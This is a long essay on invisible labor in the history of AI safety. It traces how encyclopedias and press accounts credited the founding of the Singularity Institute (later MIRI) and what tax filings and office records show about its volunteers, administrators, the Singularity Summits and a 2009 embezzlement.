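# Overlooked contributors and invisible labor in histories of AI safety

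## The usual story of AI safety and the people it leaves out

AI safety is the research and organizing aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. The field is about 25 years old, counting from its first dedicated organization. It already has a standard history, which newcomers learn from encyclopedias, popular books and the background sections of research papers. Most versions are founder-centered, explaining the field mainly through the ideas and actions of a few named people. A collective history would explain it through the joint work of many people in different roles, some of whom never published anything about AI.

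### The story in outline

The usual story begins in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its main concern became how to build a machine smarter than people that would still act in their interest. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where researchers and the administrators who kept it running worked on large risks to humanity until it closed in 2024.

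Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a badly chosen goal so effectively that nobody could stop it. The book took that idea from a small circle of enthusiasts to scientists, executives and journalists. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit whose best-known founder is the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. The conference led to an open letter calling for safety research, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund some of that research.

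More money followed. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was another big donor.

The story then moves to DeepMind, founded in 2010, OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. All three companies hired safety researchers. The story ends with governments. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models. Other countries later did the same.

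### How papers shorten it

A researcher with only a paragraph for this history can leave out nearly everything in that outline. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". They then mention *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned concerns about AI safety into five technical problems, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They give no dates for any institute, conference or funder. Yet they collected 6,442 conference papers on safety or ethics from 2020 to 2025, with 20,690 authors, and by their keyword scoring 9,634 of those people had written on safety alone.

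In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) find the field's "intellectual roots" in the same two men, although they also trace its history to the ethics of technology, the social study of science and the engineering discipline that investigates industrial accidents. Other histories start earlier. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) begin with Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that thinking machines might take control. After some decades of scattered attention, their account resumes with Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the author Brian Christian. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. Despite their different starting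 points, these histories all still begin with someone who wrote something.

Hostile accounts of AI safety often follow the same pattern. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that the field treats racism against Black people as a subject for others to address. They draw on a critique by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that explains AI safety through its prominent thinkers and their overlapping ideologies. They also use Ahmed and colleagues' description of AI safety as a community with shared commitments, methods and funders, which is closer to a collective history, but the members listed are all researchers.

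A few background sentences in a paper about something else are poor evidence of what its authors would say at length. Citation habits also contribute to these omissions, since a scholar can cite a book but has no standard way to cite the person who booked the venue. The sentences do show what passes for common knowledge. There is also good reason to name Bostrom, since *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that about a quarter of the papers in its first round of coding cited him.

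A series of famous texts does much less to explain the field's size. Silva and Oduro used a language model to help classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Based on their totals for each year, that is an increase from roughly 35 papers to roughly 1,290. The arrival of commercial chatbots must account for much of this growth. Still, someone recruited, trained and paid many of the people who wrote those papers, and it was seldom Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

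### Who drops out

Operations staff handle an organization's money, hiring, legal affairs, offices and events. Organizers run the conferences, local groups and training programs through which people enter the field. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide inviting mathematicians into the field, directs readers to two such programs, MATS and SPAR, which pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. It also lists grantmakers, including Coefficient Giving and the British government's institute. Program officers are the foundation employees who find, investigate and recommend grants, though the public is more likely to know the donor. Much of what organizers and program officers do is called field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that a research field can grow.

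Survey and forecasting researchers ask experts, and sometimes the public, when AI will reach certain abilities and how bad the consequences might be. Their figures appear in speeches and news stories, often without the researchers' names.

Women have done all of these jobs and have also written, directed and funded safety research, so a history that left them out would omit people from every role above. The same is true of people outside the English-speaking world, who do research, translate, organize and staff government institutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of what safety researchers should work on, has contributors from Shanghai AI Lab, the Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes and India's Ministry of Electronics and IT. This is good evidence of who takes part now, but it doesn't show who was active in 2010.

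Even researchers who try to include a wide range of people can miss most of these contributors. Bo and colleagues asked experts in AI safety and ethics what they think of studies with human subjects, and deliberately included independent researchers and governance practitioners who may not publish. But respondents had to identify as working on relevant research, and the team recruited mainly from a conference, contacting attendees who had, for instance, a published paper or a senior post. About 71% of the 93 respondents worked in academia, and 91% were in North America or Europe. This sample is reasonable for a study of research methods, but it would leave out some people who do the work of AI safety, such as office managers.

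### Invisible labor and three ways to vanish

Sociologists call work of this sort "invisible work." In *Invisible Work*, Arlene Kaplan Daniels (1987) started from the everyday idea that work is whatever one has to do to get paid. Because people think everyone ought to contribute to society by working, those whose efforts do not count as work seem to contribute nothing. This hurts women most, since so much of what they do is unpaid or has to fit around unpaid duties at home. Kaplan Daniels wanted a broader concept of work that included the effort of holding daily life together and of maintaining and developing institutions.

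Her term has broadened. Hatton (2017), in *Mechanisms of invisibility*, notes that it first covered women's unpaid housework and volunteering, and that scholars have since applied it to many other kinds of labor without agreeing on what "invisible" means. The broader usage matters for AI safety because many of the overlooked people were salaried. The original usage would include a volunteer who ran a reading group but exclude a foundation's salaried program officer. A research field is better served by the broader sense, in which invisible labor is work that an undertaking depends on but that people do not see, value or credit as part of it.

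Historians of science have found the same thing in laboratories. In *The Invisible Technician*, Steven Shapin (1989) described how paid assistants did much of the experimental work in seventeenth-century England, above all for Robert Boyle, but were rarely named in the published reports. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, Margaret Rossiter (1993) coined the term "Matilda effect" for the systematic under-recognition of women scientists, whose work is ignored or credited to men. She named it after the suffragist Matilda Joslyn Gage.

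People can vanish from a history in three different ways, which some invented cases will keep apart:

- Unrecorded: a volunteer spends a winter persuading a doubtful student to stay in the field, and nobody writes it down.
- Uncredited: the payroll files show that an assistant ran a workshop, but the published report names only the speakers.
- Dropped in retelling: an editor thanks a conference organizer by name in a 2009 newsletter, and every history written after 2015 gives the credit to the institute's director.

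Historians need different sources for each kind of omission. For unrecorded work, they have little except the memories of people who were there, and people forget things or remember them too favorably. Uncredited work is documented in files, but someone has to read them. Comparing early accounts with later ones can reveal names that dropped out in retelling. Rossiter makes part of this distinction too. She writes that women whose colleagues failed to recognize them in their own time have mostly stayed unrecognized, while others were well known in their day and were forgotten later because of laziness, inertia or historians with an axe to grind. The distinction also affects whether historians are to blame. A historian who omits a name found in older accounts has made a choice or a mistake, but one who never mentions the volunteer and the doubtful student has done neither.

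### When an omission is wrongful

A person can be little known without having been wronged. Rossiter imagines a woman who taught botany at Wellesley College for forty years and asks whether all scientists, all botanists or the alumnae of Wellesley ought to remember her. She concedes that "not everyone can or should be remembered by everyone else", and argues only that similar achievements should earn similar recognition.

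Anyone who claims that a person was wrongly left out has to show that the person did the work, that the work mattered, and that accounts that should mention it do not.

One of Rossiter's own examples meets every criterion. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton published an article on the "Matthew effect", the tendency of famous scientists to collect credit for work that others did or shared. His many footnotes to Harriet Zuckerman's doctoral dissertation show that he relied on her research, and Rossiter says that Zuckerman did most of the work behind the idea. The article itself gave her too little credit. It carried only Merton's name, and he later admitted that she should have been a co-author. Zuckerman went on to become a full professor at Columbia and president of the main scholarly society in her field. Whether an author is wrong to leave someone out does not depend on how well known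 that person is.

Other cases are less certain. Rossiter called the treatment of Trotula, a medieval physician of Salerno, probably the most outrageous erasure of all, but the historian Monica Green has since objected to this example because Trotula's reputation in the Middle Ages was more complicated than a story of erasure suggests.

In AI safety, it is usually hardest to show that someone's work mattered. A job title shows that someone held a post, but not what they did in it. Even if the files show that a manager kept an institute solvent, a defender of founder-centered history can reply that any competent manager would have done the same, whereas nobody else would have written *Superintelligence*. This is a strong objection, but it depends partly on how easily the institute could have found another such manager, which is not obvious for a tiny nonprofit with little money.

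Whether an account should mention the work depends on what its writer is trying to explain. When Roytburg and Miller trace the origin of some ideas in a sentence, they don't need to mention whoever arranged the flights to Puerto Rico. A writer explaining how a handful of worried people became a field with institutes, training programs and government offices should give the organizers much more credit.

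## How encyclopedias retell the founding of the Singularity Institute

Most reference works cover the founding of the Singularity Institute in one sentence, which makes it a good place to look for names that were dropped in retelling. Between 2005 and about 2018, the number of founders Wikipedia named went from two to three and then to one. Brian and Sabine Atkins ended up being described as funders.

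### Two founders, then three

Wikipedia matters more here than other encyclopedias because websites copy it and search engines quote it. Its editors started an article on the institute on April 14, 2004, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology on the Timelines wiki. On November 1, 2005, a blogger reposted the whole article under the title *Yudkowsky*.

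In that version, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the institute in Atlanta on July 22, 2000. They had met on the Extropy chat list, an online discussion group for people who hoped that technology would free humanity from disease, aging and death, and both had taken part in it for several years. They started the institute after long discussions about the risks and opportunities of machines smarter than people. Both thought that someone could, within a few decades, build an AI able to improve its own design. This version presents Brian Atkins as a partner in the thinking but doesn't mention his money, and it leaves out Sabine Atkins entirely.

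By April 7, 2011, when another blogger copied it, Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* listed the founders as Yudkowsky and the "Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins", and its opening paragraph called Yudkowsky a co-founder. This retelling restored Sabine Atkins's name, but it no longer included how the founders met, their discussions or their shared beliefs. It also no longer mentioned several early workers, such as Christian Rovner, the volunteer coordinator.

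In the 2011 version, one footnote follows the year of the founding and another follows Yudkowsky's name, but none follows the Atkinses' names. A banner at the top, dated July 2010, said that the article needed more citations and that editors might remove unsourced material. By Wikipedia's standards, the mention of the Atkinses was therefore the least supported part of the sentence, regardless of what they had done in 2000.

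### From founders to funders

The next copy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, uses the institute's newer name and probably dates from late August 2018 or the months after. Its opening sentence lists Yudkowsky as the only founder. The history section describes him as founding the institute "with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins", so the couple still appear in the article but are no longer called founders.

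Editors must have made this change after April 2011. The new sentence has footnotes to a *Financial Times* article from October 2014, a Future of Life Institute page from October 2015 and a magazine profile of Nick Bostrom from November 2015, so the version with these footnotes dates from November 2015 at the earliest.

The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) briefly describes the institute as an organization that began to operate out of Silicon Valley in 2005, whose "primary founder", a former member of the Extropian discussion group, wrote about the dangers of AI. The passage gives no names. The newer Wikipedia text also mentions the move to Silicon Valley in 2005 and Yudkowsky's involvement in the "Extropian group". An editor seems to have worked partly from the profile and left out the word "primary", its only hint of other founders. The profile's passage doesn't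 mention who paid for the institute, so the phrase about funding must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from one of the other two footnoted articles.

In the 2005 version of the article, two people agree from the start that smarter machines would be both dangerous and promising. In the later version, one man sets out to speed up AI, begins to worry about it, and turns to the risks after the institute moves to California in 2005.

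Part of this is an improvement. MIRI agrees in its own history that the original goal was to accelerate progress toward smarter-than-human AI, which the 2005 article had left out. But the date looks wrong, apparently because an editor confused the institute's move with its change of purpose. MIRI puts Yudkowsky's change of mind between 2000 and 2003, and the 2005 article lists *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length work on giving machines benevolent goals, under June 2001.

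Wikipedia's wording then spread to other sites. LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people and organizations, reprinted it, including the phrase about funding. Google's panel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a box of basic facts shown in search results, takes its description from Wikipedia and lists one founder, Yudkowsky. The panel has a line for a founder but none for an early funder, so it leaves out founders who come to be described as funders.

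As of late 2026, Wikipedia's history section still described Yudkowsky as founding the institute with the Atkinses' funding, and the fact box listed him as "Founder". The opening paragraph called him a co-founder but did not identify the other founders.

### Accounts that kept all three

The institute itself credits all three founders. MIRI writes in its history that Yudkowsky founded it "along with Brian and Sabine Atkins", and its staff page listed him as "Co-Founder" in a copy saved in March 2026 by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk.

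Timelines also lists three founders. It adds that Sabine Atkins was then named Sabine Stoeckel, and it dates the founding to July 27, five days later than the 2005 article did. The discrepancy suggests that the compilers did not copy the date from Wikipedia.

EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry in the wiki of effective altruism's main discussion site, lists the same three people in alphabetical order, which puts Yudkowsky last. According to its public revision log, editors saved ten versions between May 2021 and July 2022. They reformatted the citations and added figures for the institute's grants, then corrected the figures, but did not change the list of founders.

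These accounts are less independent than they look. The EA Forum entry cites both Timelines and an early page from the institute called "About SIAI", so the agreement may rest largely on the institute's own account. That account is still decent evidence, because an organization that had become famous through Yudkowsky had little reason to invent two other founders. The evidence would be stronger if the date of "About SIAI" were clear, but one version of the entry gave it as 2006 in the text and 2000 in the list of references. A page from 2000 would show that the institute called Sabine Atkins a founder from the beginning, while one from 2006 would be a recollection, written after the Wikipedia article that left her out.

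Journalists describe the founding differently. According to the New Statesman (2025), one of Yudkowsky's early essays on building a transhuman AI won him the attention of "enough collaborators to found" the institute. Like The New Yorker, the article mentions that other people were involved, but it does not name them.

The table sets these versions side by side.

| Date | Account | Yudkowsky | Brian Atkins | Sabine Atkins |
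|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Wikipedia, reposted as *Yudkowsky* | Founder | Founder | Absent |
| 2011 | Wikipedia | Founder | Founder | Founder |
| 2015 | The New Yorker | "Primary founder", without his name | Absent | Absent |
| About 2018 | Wikipedia, in the copy *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* | Founder | Funder | Funder |
| 2021–2022 | EA Forum | Founder | Founder | Founder |
| By 2022 | Timelines | Founder | Founder | Founder |
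| 2025 | New Statesman | Founder, with unnamed collaborators | Absent | Absent |
| 2026 | MIRI | Founder | Founder | Founder |
| Late 2026 | Wikipedia | Founder; also "co-founder" | Funder | Funder |

### The same fact in machine-written encyclopedias

LLMpedia is a research project in which different language models write encyclopedia articles without looking anything up, and each article carries a warning about errors. At least four of its articles cover the institute, under its old or new name. All four list Yudkowsky as a founder, one also lists Brian Atkins, and none lists Sabine Atkins.

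The article that includes Brian Atkins is LLMpedia's *Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, which Meta's Llama 3.3-70B generated. It lists the same two founders as Wikipedia did in 2005, Atkins among them, though the match may be a coincidence. Much of the rest is wrong. The article describes a 2015 merger with the Future of Life Institute that never happened. It doesn't mention Atkins's money, and instead claims that Google, Microsoft and IBM paid for the institute's research in the early 2000s. The institute's actual donors were transhumanists and futurists, and according to the 2005 article it raised $35,000 in a three-month drive in 2004. The Llama article also lists Elon Musk as a supporter four times.

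The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 wrote two articles about the institute, both in LLMpedia. The one under the institute's old name lists Yudkowsky as the sole founder and places the founding in Silicon Valley instead of Atlanta. The one under the new name also lists Yudkowsky as the sole founder.

The strangest mistake is in LLMpedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which lists the founders as Yudkowsky, Louie Helm and Brian Tomasik. None of the human-written accounts lists Helm or Tomasik as a founder. The "Brian" may be a trace of Brian Atkins, but that is a guess. The article also traces the institute to forums linked to LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, the blogs where Yudkowsky later became well known. Timelines dates the start of Overcoming Bias to 2006 and of LessWrong to 2009, so neither existed when the institute began.

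These articles give some reason to suspect that language models favor names that are already famous. This could happen because models learn from existing text, and text about the institute must mention Yudkowsky far more often than either of the Atkinses. Musk's repeated appearances and the story about LessWrong fit this explanation. Helm and Tomasik do not fit it well, because a model biased toward famous names would more likely have produced Bostrom or the investor Peter Thiel. Four articles on one institute are not enough to distinguish a bias toward fame from ordinary errors of recall. A better test would take many organizations with several founders of unequal fame and count which founders the models leave out.

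Models do better when given a source, though not reliably. Longterm Wiki uses Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to compare entries in its database with their sources. On March 31, 2026, the model checked the wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* record, which listed Yudkowsky as the only founder, against MIRI's own sentence. It rated the record "partial" because the sentence names three founders.

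Four days later the same model checked another entry, Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* record for Yudkowsky as "Founder & Senior Researcher", and marked it "confirmed". The verdict is defensible because Yudkowsky was one of three founders. But the model's explanation was that the source "explicitly states" that Yudkowsky founded the institute, and it omitted the Atkinses even though it quoted the sentence that names them. In another check, Longterm Wiki confirmed January 2000 as the founding date, with a stated confidence of 95%, from a source that gives only the year. The 2005 article and Timelines both put the founding in late July.

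### Correction or loss

Wikipedia's editors were arguably right. Nearly every Timelines entry from the years before the founding concerns something Yudkowsky wrote or started. He posted "The Plan to Singularity" in January 2000, and he already controlled a mailing list for people who shared its aims. According to the 2005 article, he was the institute's only official researcher until June 2004. The Atkinses appear in the Timelines entry for the founding but not in the next twelve years of entries. MIRI's history mentions them once, in its first line. An editor who knew all this might reasonably think that "founded by three people" misrepresented who set the agenda and that "with funding from" was more accurate.

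Unlike the wording in the 2005 and 2011 versions, the new phrase indicates that the Atkinses paid for something. This fits the chronology. According to Timelines, the institute accepted donations only from April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status. Somebody had to cover its costs for the first eight months, and the founders are the obvious candidates.

However, setting an institute's agenda is different from founding it. Before July 2000, Yudkowsky had the ideas, the plan and the mailing list, but no institute. That September he marked large parts of his plan obsolete, partly because the institute now existed. Another backer might have come along, but the next major one in Timelines is Thiel, who began matching other people's donations in December 2005, more than five years after the founding. A chronology built largely from announcements and publications will also contain more about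 a prolific writer than about someone who signed forms or argued over strategy in private, so the Atkinses' absence from it is weak evidence that they did little.

The editors could also have kept all three founders and added, in a few extra words, that two of them supplied early funding. The mistake about 2005 is another reason to doubt that the rewrite was purely a correction. Whoever did it seems to have relied on press coverage, and reporters had written about Yudkowsky because he was the one who published.

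Comparing the texts shows that two people first described as founders were later described as funders, and roughly when the wording changed, but not why. Wikipedia's public log of every edit, which often includes a short note from the editor, could identify the edit that made the change and might give a reason for it. The institute's articles of incorporation, which the 2005 article linked to, may show who took part in the legal founding. Neither source would show how much work each founder did.

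That gap matters most for Sabine Atkins. The 2005 article and Llama's article both name Brian Atkins as a founder but omit her, which may look like a small case of Rossiter's Matilda effect. But while her title was lost in retelling, none of these accounts ever described her part in the founding or anything she did at the institute afterward.

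## What office records show about running the Singularity Institute

The institute's records list people who rarely appear in encyclopedias. American charities file an annual tax return, Form 990, that lists their income, spending and officers' pay. The institute also posted news items, staff announcements and, from 2012, monthly newsletters, and Timelines takes many of its dates from these posts. These records are good evidence of who held which job and how much money the institute had.

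### Volunteers and a first director

In its first years the institute consisted of little more than Yudkowsky, his co-founders the Atkinses, a website and some volunteers. Even administrative news went out under Yudkowsky's name. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* preserves the 2001 announcement that the institute had become a tax-exempt charity, which came from "Senior Associate Eliezer Yudkowsky". Timelines also lists him as the author of the early news page, so historians depend on him for the names of some of the people who helped him.

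One of them was Christian Rovner, who became volunteer coordinator on September 6, 2002. A month later the institute announced a mailing list for volunteers. The records contain almost nothing else about Rovner, but they hint that the volunteers mattered. When Michael Anissimov became advocacy director in April 2004, the announcement described him as an active volunteer for two years, so he was probably already helping when Rovner took the job. The records don't show whether Rovner kept him involved or barely knew him.

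Michael Roy Ames set up a Canadian charity for the institute in 2004. Wikipedia's 2011 article mentioned the Canadian branch and its charitable status. Timelines has an entry for the day the institute opened a Twitter account, but none for the Canadian charity or for Ames.

Tyler Emerson had more influence on the institute. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director, and in March 2004 it announced the appointment of Emerson, who focused on nonprofit management, marketing and fundraising. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. That December Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000, and other donors gave enough for the institute to claim the full amount. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a conference about machines smarter than people, at Stanford University. Emerson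 left in early 2009, after two more Summits.

Timelines says in its overview that the Summit, the move and Thiel's support all happened "under Emerson's leadership", but its list of unfinished tasks still includes the question "who is Tyler Emerson?" Vipul (2024), who reviewed the chronology in *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, asked for a table showing what each leader did that was new, as opposed to what else was going on at the time. Such a table would be hard to fill in for Emerson, because the dates show that the institute changed a great deal while he was in charge, but not that he found Thiel or thought of the Summit.

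The institute's move from Atlanta may have mattered as much as its director. In the comments on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), a draft study of the tax forms, one reader suspected that the institute would never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed there. Another replied that Thiel knew how to use the internet and could afford to fly. Neither offered evidence about how Thiel came to donate.

*SIAI—An Examination* (2011), by Brandon Reinhart, a programmer with no ties to the institute, reviews its tax returns for 2002 to 2009. It found that donations rose in 2006 and kept growing, mainly because of a few large donors. In 2007 Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Zahra and Cartmell together gave more than Thiel that year, but the usual story includes only Thiel.

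Accounts of the Summits also favor famous people. Wikipedia's 2011 article lists Thiel as moderator of the first Summit, the inventor Ray Kurzweil as keynote speaker and eleven other speakers, including Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Emerson is not on the list. Reinhart describes the Summit as founded by the institute "in cooperation with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel". Someone also had to arrange seating for the roughly 1,300 people who attended the 2006 event.

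The Summits may also have helped to start the Future of Life Institute, another organization in the usual story of AI safety. Timelines quotes a claim that they played "a key causal role" in getting Max Tegmark interested in AI risk and in the institute's creation. If that is right, the people who ran the Summits also deserve some credit for its Puerto Rico conference.

### An intern and a theft

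Amy Willey Labenz started as an intern in September 2009, when Michael Vassar was the institute's president. According to Timelines, she uncovered an embezzlement that November. In December the institute hired her as chief compliance officer, partly because of her discovery, and in April 2010 it promoted her to chief operating officer. She was also executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012.

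Willey Labenz left around the end of 2012, when the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a business that teaches executives about new technology. The buyer did not continue the event in its old form. Some of the Summit's character carried over to EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference series, which she organized in some years. Her EA Forum profile lists her as Head of Events at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs those conferences.

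The institute reported $118,803 in theft for 2009, about 19% of its gross receipts of $631,794 that year. The receipts figure comes from an email that Willey Labenz sent to Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who included it in his notes on a February 2011 interview with the institute's staff (Karnofsky, 2011). The theft exceeded the $101,577 that the institute reported spending on the 2007 Summit and was more than twice the roughly $50,000 a year that Willey Labenz earned as chief operating officer. In *SIAI Fundraising*, Reinhart calculated that the institute's assets would have grown in 2009 without the theft.

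The records differ on who took the money. The tax return for 2009 refers to "a contractor". In July 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director, wrote that two former employees had stolen it. He added that the institute had won court judgments ordering them to repay everything but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. He had also once dated the theft to 2010. The tax return is better evidence for the date because the institute filed it much closer to the events. Muehlhauser may have used "employees" loosely, but that would not explain why he counted two people and the return mentions one.

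The account of who found the theft is weak in a different way, because Timelines bases it on a personal communication from Willey Labenz in May 2022, more than twelve years later. The tax return confirms the month but records only that the misappropriation "was discovered", not by whom. Nothing in the records contradicts her account, and some evidence fits it. The institute's own list of recent accomplishments supports the December hiring, and it would be odd for the institute to make an intern of three months its compliance officer for no reason. If she had not told the compilers, her part in the discovery would probably have remained uncredited.

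Her changing name makes her career harder to follow. She appears as Amy Willey in Karnofsky's notes, Amy in a 2012 comment, Amy Willey Labenz in Timelines, and Amy Labenz in her profile. A researcher who searched for only one of these names could easily miss that the same person worked on both the Summits and EA Global.

The institute already had managers, but it was an intern who noticed the large loss. How she noticed it is unknown. She may have been unusually careful, or someone may have given her the right bank statements.

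### Did better management make a difference?

Karnofsky had doubts about the institute well before he learned how it was run. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that he did not consider it a strong opportunity for donors, though he planned to attend that year's Summit. In the 2011 interview, he accepted many of the institute's controversial premises but was far from convinced that it had the right team or approach. He wanted to see impressive achievements, such as patents, publications or useful products.

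Karnofsky's long public critique followed in May 2012. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) rejected several of the institute's main arguments about AI and criticized its structure and personnel. GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. But Karnofsky had a good impression of its new leaders, especially Louie Helm, the director of development, and Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November.

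In the discussion of Karnofsky's critique, Muehlhauser largely accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence and listed recent improvements. A follow-up, apparently also by him, added that things had been getting better before he came. It also said that the institute had consolidated its bank accounts and that three or four people now checked them regularly, and it gave most of the credit for this to "Amy", who was hired in December 2009.

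Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization, and that the people he had hoped would run it while he did research had not succeeded either. This is a harsh verdict on the years under Emerson and Vassar, and it fits badly with the flattering overview in Timelines. However, Yudkowsky also wrote that the institute had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because it had enough money, and its large donations began in Emerson's time. Emerson could have been good at raising money and poor at running an office, or he could have been lucky with Thiel.

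Yudkowsky thought the institute's improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that many of them, such as a donor database and a strategic plan, had cost very little. Muehlhauser had no management experience. He read what experts recommended, asked people who had solved the problem before, and did what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice.

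A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that funding had increased several years before the improvements, and said it looked as if the institute had left money lying around until it attracted both thieves and talented staff. The remark is unkind but hard to dismiss, because if money alone had been enough, better bookkeeping should have come in 2006 or 2007.

The tax returns provide another way to test the reforms. The table's figures come from the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings. Program income came mostly from the Summit while the institute still owned it.

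| Year | Donations | Program income | Total spending | Pay below executive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 | $0 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 | $27,083 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 | $188,729 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 | $80,257 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $6,794 | $947,787 | $253,532 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $21,947 | $1,652,563 | $430,777 |

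Donations doubled between 2011 and 2013, Muehlhauser's first two full years in charge. Greater trust in the institute could explain the increase, but donors had other reasons to give. Yudkowsky had begun publishing a popular Harry Potter fan fiction in 2010, and four of the larger donors of 2013 told the institute they had first encountered it through that story. Jaan Tallinn had also started giving before Muehlhauser took over. The figures can't show how much of the increase came from better management and how much from Yudkowsky's popularity.

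Office records show how much the Summit brought in. In 2011, when Willey Labenz was the Summit's executive producer, program income made up 30% of the institute's revenue. Staff told Karnofsky early that year that the Summit was only slightly profitable, so most of this income must have gone back into the event. Reinhart had expected the Summit to lose money and was surprised that it paid for itself.

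After selling the Singularity Summit, the institute turned to mathematical research. It held one research workshop in late 2012 and five in 2013, while its total spending fell by nearly half. The workshops produced some mathematics and also brought in the institute's next executive director. Nate Soares, then at Google, attended the last workshop of 2013, joined the staff in 2014 and succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015.

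Better administration probably made it easier to run so many workshops, but the institute chose to hold them for strategic reasons. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky wanted to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems, and to leave community growth to the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate nonprofit that taught reasoning skills. Karnofsky still had doubts about the research even after the institute had tidied its accounts, and one visitor at the meeting said he didn't really know what the institute was doing or why.

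Financial controls are the clearest example of a change made by management. By 2011, according to a comment on Reinhart's study, board members could watch the bank accounts online and reviewed transactions every month. The controls still had gaps. In a comment on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a reader said that a friend who studied accounting would never donate to a charity without an outside audit, and that the two of them had looked for one and found none.

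Muehlhauser's own comments partly support the view that managers are replaceable. He wrote that many of the improvements didn't require "an Amy, a Luke, or a Louie" and were the sort of thing found in a beginner's guide to nonprofits. But the institute had gone eleven years without making them. A commenter who had watched several other nonprofits, including the Wikimedia Foundation, said that such groups often take years to learn what later seems obvious. So although the skill was common elsewhere, the institute had trouble finding people who would use it.

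### Hours, favors and ideas

One reason may be that the institute did not reward office work. From 2009 it ran a Visiting Fellows program, which brought promising people to live and work with its staff for a few months. In the discussion of the critique, one commenter recalled that an internal system scored fellows on things like conference papers and popularity on the LessWrong blog, but gave no points for administrative work other than cleaning the house and driving people around. When the commenter offered to help run the institute, someone replied that he was "too competent" and should do something more useful, such as start another business.

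Another participant remembered the program differently, as partly a way to find replacements for the existing managers. This person also recalled that Anna Salamon, who ran it for a time, had read introductory management books and tried to apply them. Both commenters were looking back after a public embarrassment and may have remembered what suited their views. The scoring system, at least, is a specific detail that other fellows could have disputed.

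The financial records leave out most of this work. ProPublica's figures for 2010 show no wages for anyone below executive level, although the fellows did research and some people presumably washed dishes. According to Karnofsky's notes, in early 2011 some fellows received $1,500 a month plus room and board, while others received only room and board. The 2009 return lists Yudkowsky and Vassar as working 60 hours a week each. No comparable figure exists for the volunteers, although by September 2012 the institute had enough of them to adopt an online system for managing them. Their tasks included proofreading and giving the institute's website good ratings on a service that warned people about untrustworthy sites.

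Reinhart conceded that "tax documents can only tell us so much" and wanted a fuller account of what the staff did each month. The monthly newsletters later provided some of this, but they rarely mentioned small decisions. At the 2010 Summit, for example, the organizers avoided the hotel's expensive catering by serving food and coffee at a nearby branch of Boudin, a San Francisco bakery. A comment on Reinhart's study records this arrangement but doesn't name the person who thought of it.

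## What members of the Future of Humanity Institute say about its administrators

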